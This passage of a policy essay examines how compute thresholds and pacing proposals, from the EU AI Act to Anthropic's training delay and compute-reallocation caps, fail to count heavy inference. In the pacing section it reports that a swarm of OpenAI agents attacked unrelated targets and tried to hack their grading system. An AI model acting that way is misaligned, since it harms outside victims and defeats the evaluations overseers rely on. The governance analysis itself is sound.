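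Ansari says the EU Act, the Biden order and the UK's voluntary code do not address inference. This is true of inference at deployment, but the EU rules fully count the inference used to produce private training data toward a model's training compute.

### The promise not to advance the frontier

Anthropic's supposed commitment not to advance the frontier, the best-known voluntary undertaking on the subject, may never have existed. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, came away from contact with Amodei with the impression that the company had committed to "not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The writer Gwern Branwen reported a similar understanding, and the impression was common around 2022. But Anthropic never made a firm public commitment. Asked after the release of Claude 3 in March 2024 whether it had a policy against releasing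 models significantly beyond the state of the art, Anthropic said it did not, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art when it came out.

The argument revived in June 2024 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 64% of the problems in Anthropic's internal test of coding agents, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus. Some observers thought a modest step past the best public model could be compatible with the supposed promise. Others replied that Anthropic should get no credit for a promise it had not explained. The company's written safety policy instead based release decisions on the harm a model could do, regardless of what competitors had released, so it did not bar Anthropic from releasing a model that was ahead of theirs.

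Even a firm promise in those words would not have covered a high-inference demonstration. OpenAI set the ARC-AGI record with a model that it did not launch. GPT-5.2 Pro, which it did launch, greatly improved the score a customer could get on ARC-AGI-1 for $12 per puzzle, but only slightly improved on the best score at any price. The promise would have left unclear which of these comparisons counted.

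Labs' written safety policies contained compute triggers, which determined when to test a model but did not limit its capability. In their first versions, OpenAI's policy called for tests after every doubling of "effective compute" during training, Anthropic's after every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after every sixfold increase. Effective compute is meant to account for both raw FLOP and more efficient training methods. According to Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not reach the fourfold trigger, despite its jump in coding ability.

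The unit, effective compute, was also vague. Suppose a lab trains an unusually small model on more data than normal, using three times its predecessor's compute for about the same performance. It then trains a normally proportioned model with three times as much compute again. If effective compute means FLOP adjusted only for better methods, each step is a threefold increase, below the fourfold threshold, even though the last model used nine times the original compute. If it means the compute a standard recipe would need for the same performance, the first step is no increase and the second is ninefold, which triggers the tests.

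Neither definition includes compute spent on running a finished model. Anthropic and Google DeepMind planned tests every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning. Those tests would also have given them a regular chance to try a larger inference budget.

### The pacing essays and the delayed training run

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. Amodei gave two reasons. AI had become good enough at AI research to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, in what became known as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. The agents also tried to hack the system that graded them.

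Both dangers come from running models at scale. The essay first proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access. It then proposes coordination among companies in democratic countries, including limits on the rate of unchecked progress, followed by coordination with governments such as China's. Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Outsiders now have no right to watch a private run by 10,000 agents, but an embedded evaluator could at least see it.

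*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic also announced measures of its own.

The most publicised of these measures delayed the pretraining of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the essay's explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and says that no incident prompted the delay.

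The delay covers one pretraining run. Anthropic can still continue RL on existing models, run them with any inference budget and publish the results. It could also use the chips meant for the postponed run for inference, though nothing suggests that it plans to. Chips reach perhaps 40% of their rated speed in training and 10% in inference, so a developer that has set aside enough chip time for a training run of 10^26 FLOP could instead use it for about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP of inference. By the rough estimate used earlier for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes search, that is enough for nearly a hundred searches of the same size.

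Another measure does restrict inference. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models. The wait applies only to that use, so the model could spend its first day on an open problem in mathematics. If Anthropic uses ordinary inference budgets to judge whether a model advances the frontier, it could miss one whose advantage shows up only with thousands of attempts.

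Critics outside Anthropic thought the measures too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the essay but would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published Lifland's reply, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A pause on research and development would also cover much more inference than a delay to pretraining, since a lab's agents do a growing share of the research.

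OpenAI's proposed limits have a similar gap. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, examine a simple version in which labs would agree not to train models with lower pretraining loss for at least a few months. They think this would be good, but not as good as other ways to slow down. They note that Pachocki listed advances outside pretraining among the proposal's weaknesses, and add that labs could game the measure. For example, a model trained without the letter Z could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly.

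### Four cases

The table shows which of four cases each rule would cover if it applied to the company at the time. In the first, ARC Prize runs the o3 preview with 6 samples per puzzle, and in the second, it runs the same model with 1,024. In the third, a customer buys thousands of samples from a released model and uses a private selector to pick the best. In the fourth, a lab uses thousands of agents running an unreleased model to work on an open problem, as OpenAI did with Navier–Stokes.

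A literal reading applies a rule to what its text covers. Counting all development compute includes every FLOP a developer spends building, testing or using a model before release. Reading a rule by its purpose applies it to the kind of event the rule is meant to cover.

| Rule | Literal reading | Counting all development compute | By purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 10^25 FLOP | None | Both o3 runs and the agent team, adding 3% of the threshold at most | All four |
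| State laws, 10^26 FLOP | None | Both o3 runs and the agent team, adding 0.3% at most | The agent team, and the customer if the task is dangerous |
| Supposed promise not to advance the frontier with a launch | None | None | Both o3 runs and the agent team |
| Delay of the next pretraining run | None | Both o3 runs and the agent team | The agent team |

Read literally, the rules are easy to apply because no case changes a model's weights or releases a new model. Under the EU rules, however, if OpenAI trains a new model on what its agents wrote while working on the Millennium problems, and keeps that text private, the compute used to generate the training text counts toward the new model's total. It is unclear whether that would include output from every failed group of agents. The Commission counts discarded samples when a developer generates data for training, but these agents were trying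 to solve equations.

Counting all development compute changes which spending formally counts but has almost no practical effect. The 1,024-sample run on the semi-private puzzles comes to roughly 0.01% of the EU threshold, and the Navier–Stokes search to about 3%. The Commission accepts estimates of training compute within 30% of the true figure, so even the largest publicly known search would fall within the permitted error. The customer's spending still doesn't count because the customer isn't the developer. A rule could cover these cases by weighting inference much more heavily than training, but the conversion rates between the two are unreliable.

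Judged by its purpose, the EU Act reaches furthest, because its underlying test is what a model can do. The o3 preview already had the best score on the leaderboard with 6 samples, which would be some evidence of frontier capabilities, though a puzzle benchmark is narrow. The 1,024-sample run scored 11.8 points higher with the same model, so it gives the Commission no second model to classify. It would mainly be a reason for the Commission to insist on testing with large budgets.

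In the customer's case, much depends on somebody noticing the result. A company that sells a model with systemic risk has to keep assessing that risk for the model's whole life, so a customer's surprising result should lead it to test the model again. But the customer might instead run gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's small open-weight model, on rented chips. That model's estimated training compute is above the 10^23 FLOP at which the guidelines start to treat a model as general-purpose, but only about a twentieth of the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission could designate it as a model with systemic risk, but only after learning of the result, and the customer has no duty to tell anyone.

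Commentators disagree about whether the Act covers the agent team. Ord thinks the threshold requires oversight only when a company places the model on the EU market. Ansari cites a legal analysis in which Matteo Pistillo concludes that the Act applies to internally deployed AI systems with only narrow exceptions, though nobody has worked out what the duties would mean for inference. The Commission's broad definition of a model may narrow the disagreement. The unreleased model that OpenAI used for Navier–Stokes was probably a later version of an existing one. If the existing model was already on the EU market, the unreleased version would legally be the same model, and the duty to keep assessing its risks would cover it. A model from a fresh pretraining run would not be covered in this way.

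The state laws aim to prevent catastrophic harm, so they have little to do with coloured grids or fluid flow. They are more relevant to large agent teams because of how the agents might behave while they work. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports a complaint by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. That incident involved an agent team and had actual victims, and a test based only on training compute wrongly excluded it.

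Judging by purpose gives less certain answers for the voluntary promises. If the point of not advancing the frontier was to avoid speeding up a race, publishing a record could defeat that purpose as easily as launching a model, but there is little evidence that o3's record sped up competitors. The reasons given for the pretraining delay were security and alignment. Running thousands of agents on an unreleased model raises concerns about both, but a test by ARC Prize raises few new ones. An outside customer can't breach a lab's promise, though the lab should have considered such customers before it released the model.

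### Compute as a first filter

All four cases concern inference on top of a given training run. The thresholds are also becoming less effective at covering the training runs themselves. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Many used "considerably less", according to the passage backslashN quotes. The figures include RL, but Anthropic apparently didn't specify whether they include the generation of synthetic data, so they may not match a European count.

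A Claude model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP is not a frontier model under California's definition, even if it was the most capable in the world at release. Anthropic probably remains covered, because one larger model is enough to make it a frontier developer. But the law would not require a release report for its smaller models. A commenter on backslashN's post points out that a fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and training methods have since become three times as efficient, a developer could now match it with 10^26.

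Anthropic has recommended since June that regulators lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that the change would burden smaller companies, since leading models take about 10^27 FLOP. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens that comparison, because it implies that some models that advanced the frontier used less than ten times the proposed threshold. The concern for smaller companies is fair if compute is the only test, since renting chips for a 10^25 run might cost only about $7 million. A revenue test like California's would exempt most of them.

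Lowering the threshold is consistent with Heim and Koessler's defence of compute thresholds as a first filter, since a filter can be useful even if it makes many mistakes. Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) is much more critical of thresholds. According to Ansari's summary, Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is neither stable nor steadily increasing, and that thresholds ignore how people can get more from a model depending on how they use it.

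The disagreement depends largely on which mistakes a filter makes. If it flags a harmless model, an evaluator wastes some time before clearing it, but if it misses a dangerous model, nobody has to look again. Heavy inference causes only the second kind of mistake, because it can make a model more capable than its training compute suggests, but not less. Hooker's criticism is therefore strongest where inference is involved.

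Regulators could lower the training-compute threshold to account for inference spending, but probably not by enough. For tasks with easily checked answers, the threshold might have to be 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the European Commission considers a model general-purpose. That would flag far too many models for anyone to examine closely.

*The Inference Gap*, by Caparelli Piochi, cites DeepSeek's R1 as a highly capable model that already falls below the EU's training-compute threshold. R1 took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly a third of the threshold, and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. The example illustrates the threshold's weakness well, but it is poor evidence that inference is the cause. Both models reason at length, so R1 was not making up for a smaller training run by reasoning longer than a model that answered directly. Efficient training probably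 explains more of R1's performance.

Caparelli Piochi also warns that the total inference compute behind agents can far exceed the compute that trained their model. This can easily be true of all the tasks a popular model ever does combined, but it is not yet true of single tasks. Even the Navier–Stokes search took only about 7% of the compute that trained R1, by the rough estimate above. A filter based on the size of any one training or inference run would miss it.

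Ord and Ansari both keep the thresholds as a preliminary screen, and the 2026 results give this approach some support. The largest demonstrations have combined heavy inference with the labs' newest models, which are the most likely to exceed 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold at that level should still identify most of the companies able to set records. It is much worse at finding smaller models that a determined user could bring up to last year's frontier with heavy inference. The EU can designate those models by their capabilities, but this helps only if someone has paid for the expensive test.

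## Rules that would count inference

A rule can count heavy inference only if someone measures it, and the proposals differ mainly in what gets measured. The table applies five rules to the four cases from the previous section: the o3 preview with 6 samples per puzzle, the same model with 1,024, a customer who samples a released model thousands of times, and a lab's team of agents working on an open problem. "Yes" means the rule would count the extra inference spending or the resulting score, not only the model's training run.

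| Rule | o3, 6 samples | o3, 1,024 samples | Customer's sampling | Agent team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower training threshold for reasoning models | No | No | No | No |
| Capability test at a stated budget | Yes | If the budget is large enough | If the budget is large enough | Probably not |
| Best score within a $10,000 limit | Yes | No | Only if it beats other systems at that price | No |
| Limit on pretraining loss | No | No | No | No |
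| Cap on compute for improving capabilities | Unclear | Unclear | No | Probably |

### A lower threshold for reasoning models

The smallest change, which Ord suggests, keeps the training-compute threshold but lowers it for models that have had reasoning training. Developers would still estimate training compute as they do now, but the stricter duties would apply at a lower level of training compute for any model that can turn extra inference into better answers.

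How much lower the threshold should be depends on how far inference can increase before the gains flatten. At Ord's rate, each tenfold increase in inference is equivalent to three to ten times more pretraining. If gains flatten after a hundredfold increase, inference could replace 9 to 100 times the training compute, and the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP should fall to between 10^23 and 10^24 for reasoning models. If they flatten after a thousandfold increase, it should fall to between 10^22 and 4 × 10^23. DeepSeek's R1, at about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, would exceed all of these thresholds. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, at 5.5 × 10^23, would fall below a threshold of 10^24 but exceed the others.

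The separate category for reasoning models made more sense when o1 was new. Almost every leading model now has reasoning training, so a special threshold for such models has nearly the same effect as lowering the threshold for everyone. The training can also take little compute. Muennighoff and colleagues turned an ordinary Alibaba model into a passable reasoning model with about seven chip-hours of fine-tuning. Anyone who downloads open weights could therefore move a model into the stricter category in an afternoon, and regulators would have to decide whether the duties fall on that person or on the original developer.

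This rule costs little to administer and does not intrude on users' privacy, because no one has to look at how they use the model. But that also means it applies the same way whether a user draws 6 samples or 1,024. It would mostly subject more models to testing, which helps only if the testers spend enough on inference.

### Tests at a stated budget

An evaluator could instead let a model spend a fixed amount on each task and record its score, with the stricter duties starting at a certain score. The effect of such a rule would depend heavily on the amount allowed. The EU has gone part of the way. Ord notes that its code of practice requires developers above the training threshold to account for inference compute.

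Whether a rule based on capability covers a model can depend on how many tokens testers let the model use. Suppose a rule applied to any model that could reliably do cybersecurity tasks that take a skilled person three hours. In the AI Security Institute's tests, with 2.5 million tokens per task, a weaker model managed tasks of about 40 minutes and the best models managed tasks of about 2 hours, so the rule would cover none of them. With 50 million tokens, the weaker model reached 4 hours and the best models 14, so the rule would cover all of them.

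A token limit is only part of a budget. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one piece of software around it and 99.9% with another, and the second run was cheaper. The evaluator would also need to specify the software, the number of attempts and how to choose among them.

The right budget also varies by task. Ord points out that a user can spend a thousand times more on a hard mathematics problem than on a simple one, whereas scaling up pretraining produces a larger model that is more expensive to use on every problem. One budget for all tests would waste money on medical questions, where scores level off early, and stop too soon on hacking, where they keep rising. A better rule would have the evaluator raise the budget until the score stopped improving or the cost passed what a plausible misuser could pay. The cost limit would be high for cyberattacks, since Anthropic's agents used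 about $100,000 of compute at customer prices to find the attack on a signature scheme.

A test of a hundred tasks at 50 million tokens each uses 5 billion tokens. If the agents mostly read text, at the $2 per million that Steinberger's coding project averaged, the test would cost about $10,000. If every token were an output token at GPT-6 Astra's price, it would cost $250,000. A regulator could afford either. But a hundred tasks at the scale of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes search would cost $650 million, so nobody is going to routinely test what 10,000 agents can do. The extrapolation methods of Schaeffer and colleagues and of Iyengar can use a small test to estimate the results of many more attempts, but they assume the attempts are separate, whereas agents in a team build on each other's results.

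Testing o3 with 6 samples per puzzle would have found the 75.7% score, but finding the 87.5% score would have taken 57 million tokens per puzzle. This rule handles the customer's case better than most rules do, because an evaluator can find out before release what a buyer could do with a given amount of money, so no one has to monitor the buyers.

Governments would need staff and access to run such tests. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends that the US government learn to measure frontier capabilities well, using a single index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, some private benchmarks and outside evaluators who can test unreleased models. The government would use the results to tighten or loosen other limits. Even with an index, a regulator would still have to set the inference budget for testing by choosing between public settings and the best internal ones.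 Anthropic mixed the two when it compared its models with OpenAI's.

### A frontier with a price limit

A definition of the frontier could include price, following ARC Prize's old leaderboard rule, which admitted only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run on the whole test. An evaluator would record each system's score and cost, and count a result as an advance only if it beat earlier results within the price limit.

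Whether a result counts as an advance can depend on the spending limit. For example, a rule could require a gain of at least five points over the same company's best earlier score within the limit. On the 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, OpenAI's o3 preview scored 75.7% with 6 samples for $2,680 and 87.5% with 1,024 samples for about $456,000. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for $1,164. That would count as an advance under a $10,000 limit, which excludes the more expensive o3 run, but not under a $500,000 limit, where the gain is three points.

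| Limit for 100 puzzles | o3 preview, 1,024 samples | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | Too expensive to count | Too expensive to count |
| $10,000 | Too expensive to count | Advance of 14.8 points |
| $1 million | Advance of 11.8 points | Gain of 3 points, not an advance |

Under a $10,000 limit on inference spending, OpenAI's December 2025 result counts as advancing the frontier, but its most expensive run from December 2024 does not. Under a $1 million limit, only the 2024 run counts. Under a $500 limit, or the $5 per puzzle that ARC Prize paid people, neither counts.

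A limit near a human wage suits a worry about jobs, while a far higher one suits a worry about a single successful cyberattack. Publishing the whole curve of score against cost, as the AI Security Institute recommends, would therefore be more useful than choosing one limit, because each rule could specify the relevant point on the curve. Developers that already test their models at several settings could do this for little extra money.

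Price is a poor unit for a legal rule, however, because the developer sets it. When OpenAI cut the price of the released o3 by 80%, a result that would have cost $40,000 fell to $8,000, under the $10,000 limit, although OpenAI said the model was unchanged. An unreleased model has no price, so whether the o3 preview's 6-sample run met the limit depended on which other model's price ARC Prize used. A rule could count chip-hours instead, but then developers would have to disclose them.

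This rule gives a sensible answer in the customer's case. Sunkaraneni and colleagues' system for sampling a small model only matched Claude Opus 4.5 at about a dollar per task, so it was no advance at that price, however clever its selection method. The rule works badly for the Navier–Stokes search, which cost around $6.5 million, far over any limit that suits a leaderboard, and had no earlier score to beat because nobody had solved the problem.

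### A limit on pretraining loss

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed a limit based on what a training run achieved, which avoids the argument over how much compute a good model needs. Pachocki writes about perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A loss of 0.7 is a perplexity of about 2, so the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones.

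The proposal depends on Pachocki's view that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of text. If that is right, surprising new abilities should appear as loss falls. Davidmanheim quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's measure reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, though Pachocki does not know what they will be. Pachocki also expects the main ways of auditing a model's behaviour to work less well by then. The milestone for crossing a limit might be, for example, a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

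A limit based on loss would give developers early notice. Kaplan says researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so a developer would know it was approaching the limit before doing any RL or spending anything on heavy inference. But Kaplan objects to basing a limit on loss. According to Lorica, one objection is that labs would have an incentive to get more out of RL, which has its own alignment problems. Another is that labs could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

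The first objection applies to inference too. A lab that has agreed not to lower its loss still has its chips, and the obvious uses for them are more RL, longer reasoning and bigger teams of agents. The limit would not restrict any of the four cases and might make some of them more common. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on Anthropic's index, which indicates how much progress such a limit would still allow.

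How much this matters depends on whether further progress needs better pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build still smarter systems without breaking the limit. Mowshowitz thinks a measure of pretraining misses "at least half the picture", but he still wants every lab to publish it.

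The second objection concerns what Larsen and colleagues call overhang. While the limit holds, researchers keep discovering better algorithms that their company can't yet use in a large run. If the limit ends, or the company breaks it, the company can quickly catch up with the old trend, and in the meantime a competitor might steal the discoveries. Larsen and colleagues reply that delay is still worth having unless the later burst reduces safety by more than the extra time improved it. They add that nearly every way of slowing AI has the same problem, including the compute caps they prefer, because a lab under a cap could later move its chips back to research.

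Comparing models by loss per token can mislead when companies split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Two models might predict a 750-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one company's software splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,500, the first model's loss per token is 0.9 and the second's is 0.6. A limit of 0.7 would then stop only the second company, though its model is no better. Loss per word would be 1.2 for both. Davidmanheim raised this problem about Anthropic and OpenAI, and several OpenAI employees replied that it was easy to correct and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal.

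The test text matters at least as much. Anthropic measured a loss of 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, far below the 0.68 to 0.7 at which Pachocki expects transformative abilities, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures are not on the same scale. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for all the companies. It would have to stay out of everyone's training data. It should also be large, since OpenAI admits that it has little held-out data and Ord suspects that the recent acceleration is partly a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz, who reports Ord's view, doubts it.

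Even with an agreed scale, nobody would know when the limit would start to bind. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. A limit set 0.05 below the current best model's loss would take more than two years to reach at the old rate and about four months at the new one.

Larsen and colleagues support the proposal despite its gaps, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, though Pachocki's essay doesn't name one. They argue that a first common standard is easier to extend than to create, and that it could be extended to cover abilities gained outside pretraining. In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that rules should restrict AI research itself rather than which models a lab may train, since a lab restricted only in its training would go on accumulating better methods.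 Davidmanheim would first stop all training until developers had agreed on rules. The objection from heavy inference supports Stein-Perlman's view, because the research that improves models already consists largely of running them.

### Capping the compute that improves models

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job on its chips and publish how it divides its computing time. Regulators or the companies themselves could then cap the share that goes to improving capabilities. In their example, a company with no cap uses 66% of its compute to improve capabilities and 19% to serve customers. With a cap, those shares become 20% and 51%.

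The log would record who started each job, the type of chip and number of chip-hours it used, the model and data it involved, and whether its output later went into training. The company would convert different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100, then use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs. About every two weeks, it would publish the totals, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 jobs it had classified as unrelated to capabilities, picked at random with probability proportional to their compute. An outside auditor would check the result. Dean and Larsen think the basic method is too weak when a company has a strong motive to cheat, but that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6%.

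Dean and Larsen would count compute towards the cap if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. This includes training, experiments on algorithms and data, generating training data, and internal inference that serves any of these. Their rule covers much more inference than the EU's. The EU exempts experiments that only teach researchers something, but these are a central case under Dean and Larsen's rule, which also counts compute used to generate training data even if the data is published.

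Heavy use by an outside customer counts as serving customers, however many samples the customer buys. Any of that traffic the company later trains on, directly or after paraphrasing it, counts as capabilities work instead. In Dean and Larsen's example, this traffic accounts for 2% of all compute.

A costly internal demonstration is harder to classify. Dean and Larsen treat evaluations and internal coding agents as internal inference, which they divide into work with significant effects on capabilities and work without them. If OpenAI trained on what its Navier–Stokes agents wrote, the search would clearly count as capabilities work. If it only published the proof, the direct effect on its models might be small. Westover and Sheffield (2026) offer some principles for such cases in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* They start from the option of counting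 everything an AI company does, which would be robust and easy to judge. They make exceptions so that companies can put the remaining compute into safety, and because outside access spreads power and information about what models can do. They also prefer wrongly counting a harmless activity to wrongly excusing one that speeds up AI progress.

By those principles, the Navier–Stokes search should probably count, because it was not safety research and gave no outsider access to the model. The o3 preview's runs are more doubtful, because ARC Prize is an outside body and the test was meant to show the public what the model could do. If OpenAI had made the same runs privately to guide its next model, they would be capabilities work.

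The amounts are tiny whichever way a regulator decides. By the rough estimate used earlier, the Navier–Stokes search took 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 720,000 hours on an H100 running at a tenth of its rated speed. A hypothetical company with a million such chips has 336 million chip-hours in a two-week reporting period, and the search would use 0.2% of them. The four o3 runs would use less than 0.003%. Both are far below the 6% error that Dean and Larsen hope for. Westover and Sheffield accept this because they regard activities that use little compute as negligible for their purpose.

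The random sample of projects would be better than the totals at revealing such a search. If the company had filed the search under research unrelated to capabilities, which takes 4% of compute in Dean and Larsen's example, the search would make up about 5% of that category. Thirty random draws would then have about a four-in-five chance of including it, compared with about one in fifty for a run as small as o3's.

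The cap therefore limits the speed of progress, and a single record-setting run barely counts against it. It does affect expensive runs as a whole, because under a 20% cap every agent team draws on the same limited supply of chips as the next model. As an odd side effect, if customers' share of compute rises from about a fifth to about half, inference should become more plentiful and probably cheaper, making it easier for a customer to buy a thousand samples.

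The AI Futures Project would set minimums instead. In its suggested version, at least 70% of a company's compute serves outside customers, and at least 25% goes to safety research whose code and results the company publishes, with limited exceptions. That leaves at most 5% for everything else, including capabilities research and record attempts. Heavy use by customers would count toward the 70%. Companies would have to agree not to train on customer traffic or buy AI-generated data from outside, so that they couldn't use the customer share to get training data.

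Publication replaces the hard judgement about what counts as safety research. A company that used the published share for capabilities work would pay for all the compute and give the results to its competitors. The project acknowledges that too much openness could make the research less useful, because companies would keep their best code out of it, and suggests starting at 5%. It also acknowledges that a constant share would cause most of its delay while AI is still relatively weak, although the delay would be more valuable later, when the risks are greater and AI systems could help with safety work.

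Two of the project's other options apply to inference more directly. One would allow companies to use a model for AI research only if its training had finished at least nine months earlier, a much longer wait than the 14 days Anthropic has adopted. It would not restrict the Navier–Stokes agents, since fluid flow isn't AI research, but it would restrict a lab's coding agents. Auditors would have to read enough of a model's activity to tell AI research from other work.

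The other proposal would have several outside bodies, each with the same access as an employee, estimate how much existential risk a company's operations create over a coming period. The project suggests an average limit of roughly 1% a month for each company. Only this proposal would judge 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model by what they might do, regardless of their cost or scores. But no one knows how to estimate these risks well, and a government could misuse the rule against a company it disliked. Auditors can check compute shares, though they are a much worse measure of danger.

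### Privacy and ordinary use

Rules that apply to the developer's own compute place little burden on customers. Dean and Larsen's log records each customer's account key and token count, and keeps the text unless the company has promised to retain nothing. An auditor could confirm that a job served a customer without learning much about what the customer wanted.

A rule aimed at heavy customers would be more intrusive. Ansari's 2026 review covers twenty ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules when people use a model. For fifteen of them, at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology in production, though this is not yet a working regulatory system. Ansari also warns that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not, and that the law on it is less developed than the technology. A cloud company can usually identify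 the few customers who rent thousands of chips for training, whereas inference arrives as an enormous number of small requests, many of them generated automatically by software.

A rule triggered by a customer's total tokens would pick out the wrong people. Steinberger's coding agents used more than four times as many tokens as the Navier–Stokes agents wrote. Most of those were probably text the agents read, but a simple count would include them anyway. The Claude model that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis wrote 14 million tokens, which a busy programmer's agents might use in a day. To find out which customer was doing something dangerous, a regulator would have to look at the content, including the work of a great many innocent people.

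Tests before release avoid this problem because they concern the model and not its users. Rules for open-weight models also have to rely mostly on testing, since anyone can run these models without a provider keeping a log. Ord notes that heavy inference does not need the large, concentrated data centres that big pretraining runs do, so inspectors who watch for such sites could miss it. Ord's point that someone who steals a model still has to pay to run it also applies to someone who downloads one. This makes the weights less valuable to anyone who wants to serve millions of people, but it is little obstacle to someone who wants a few answers, who may already have a copy of gpt-oss-20b.
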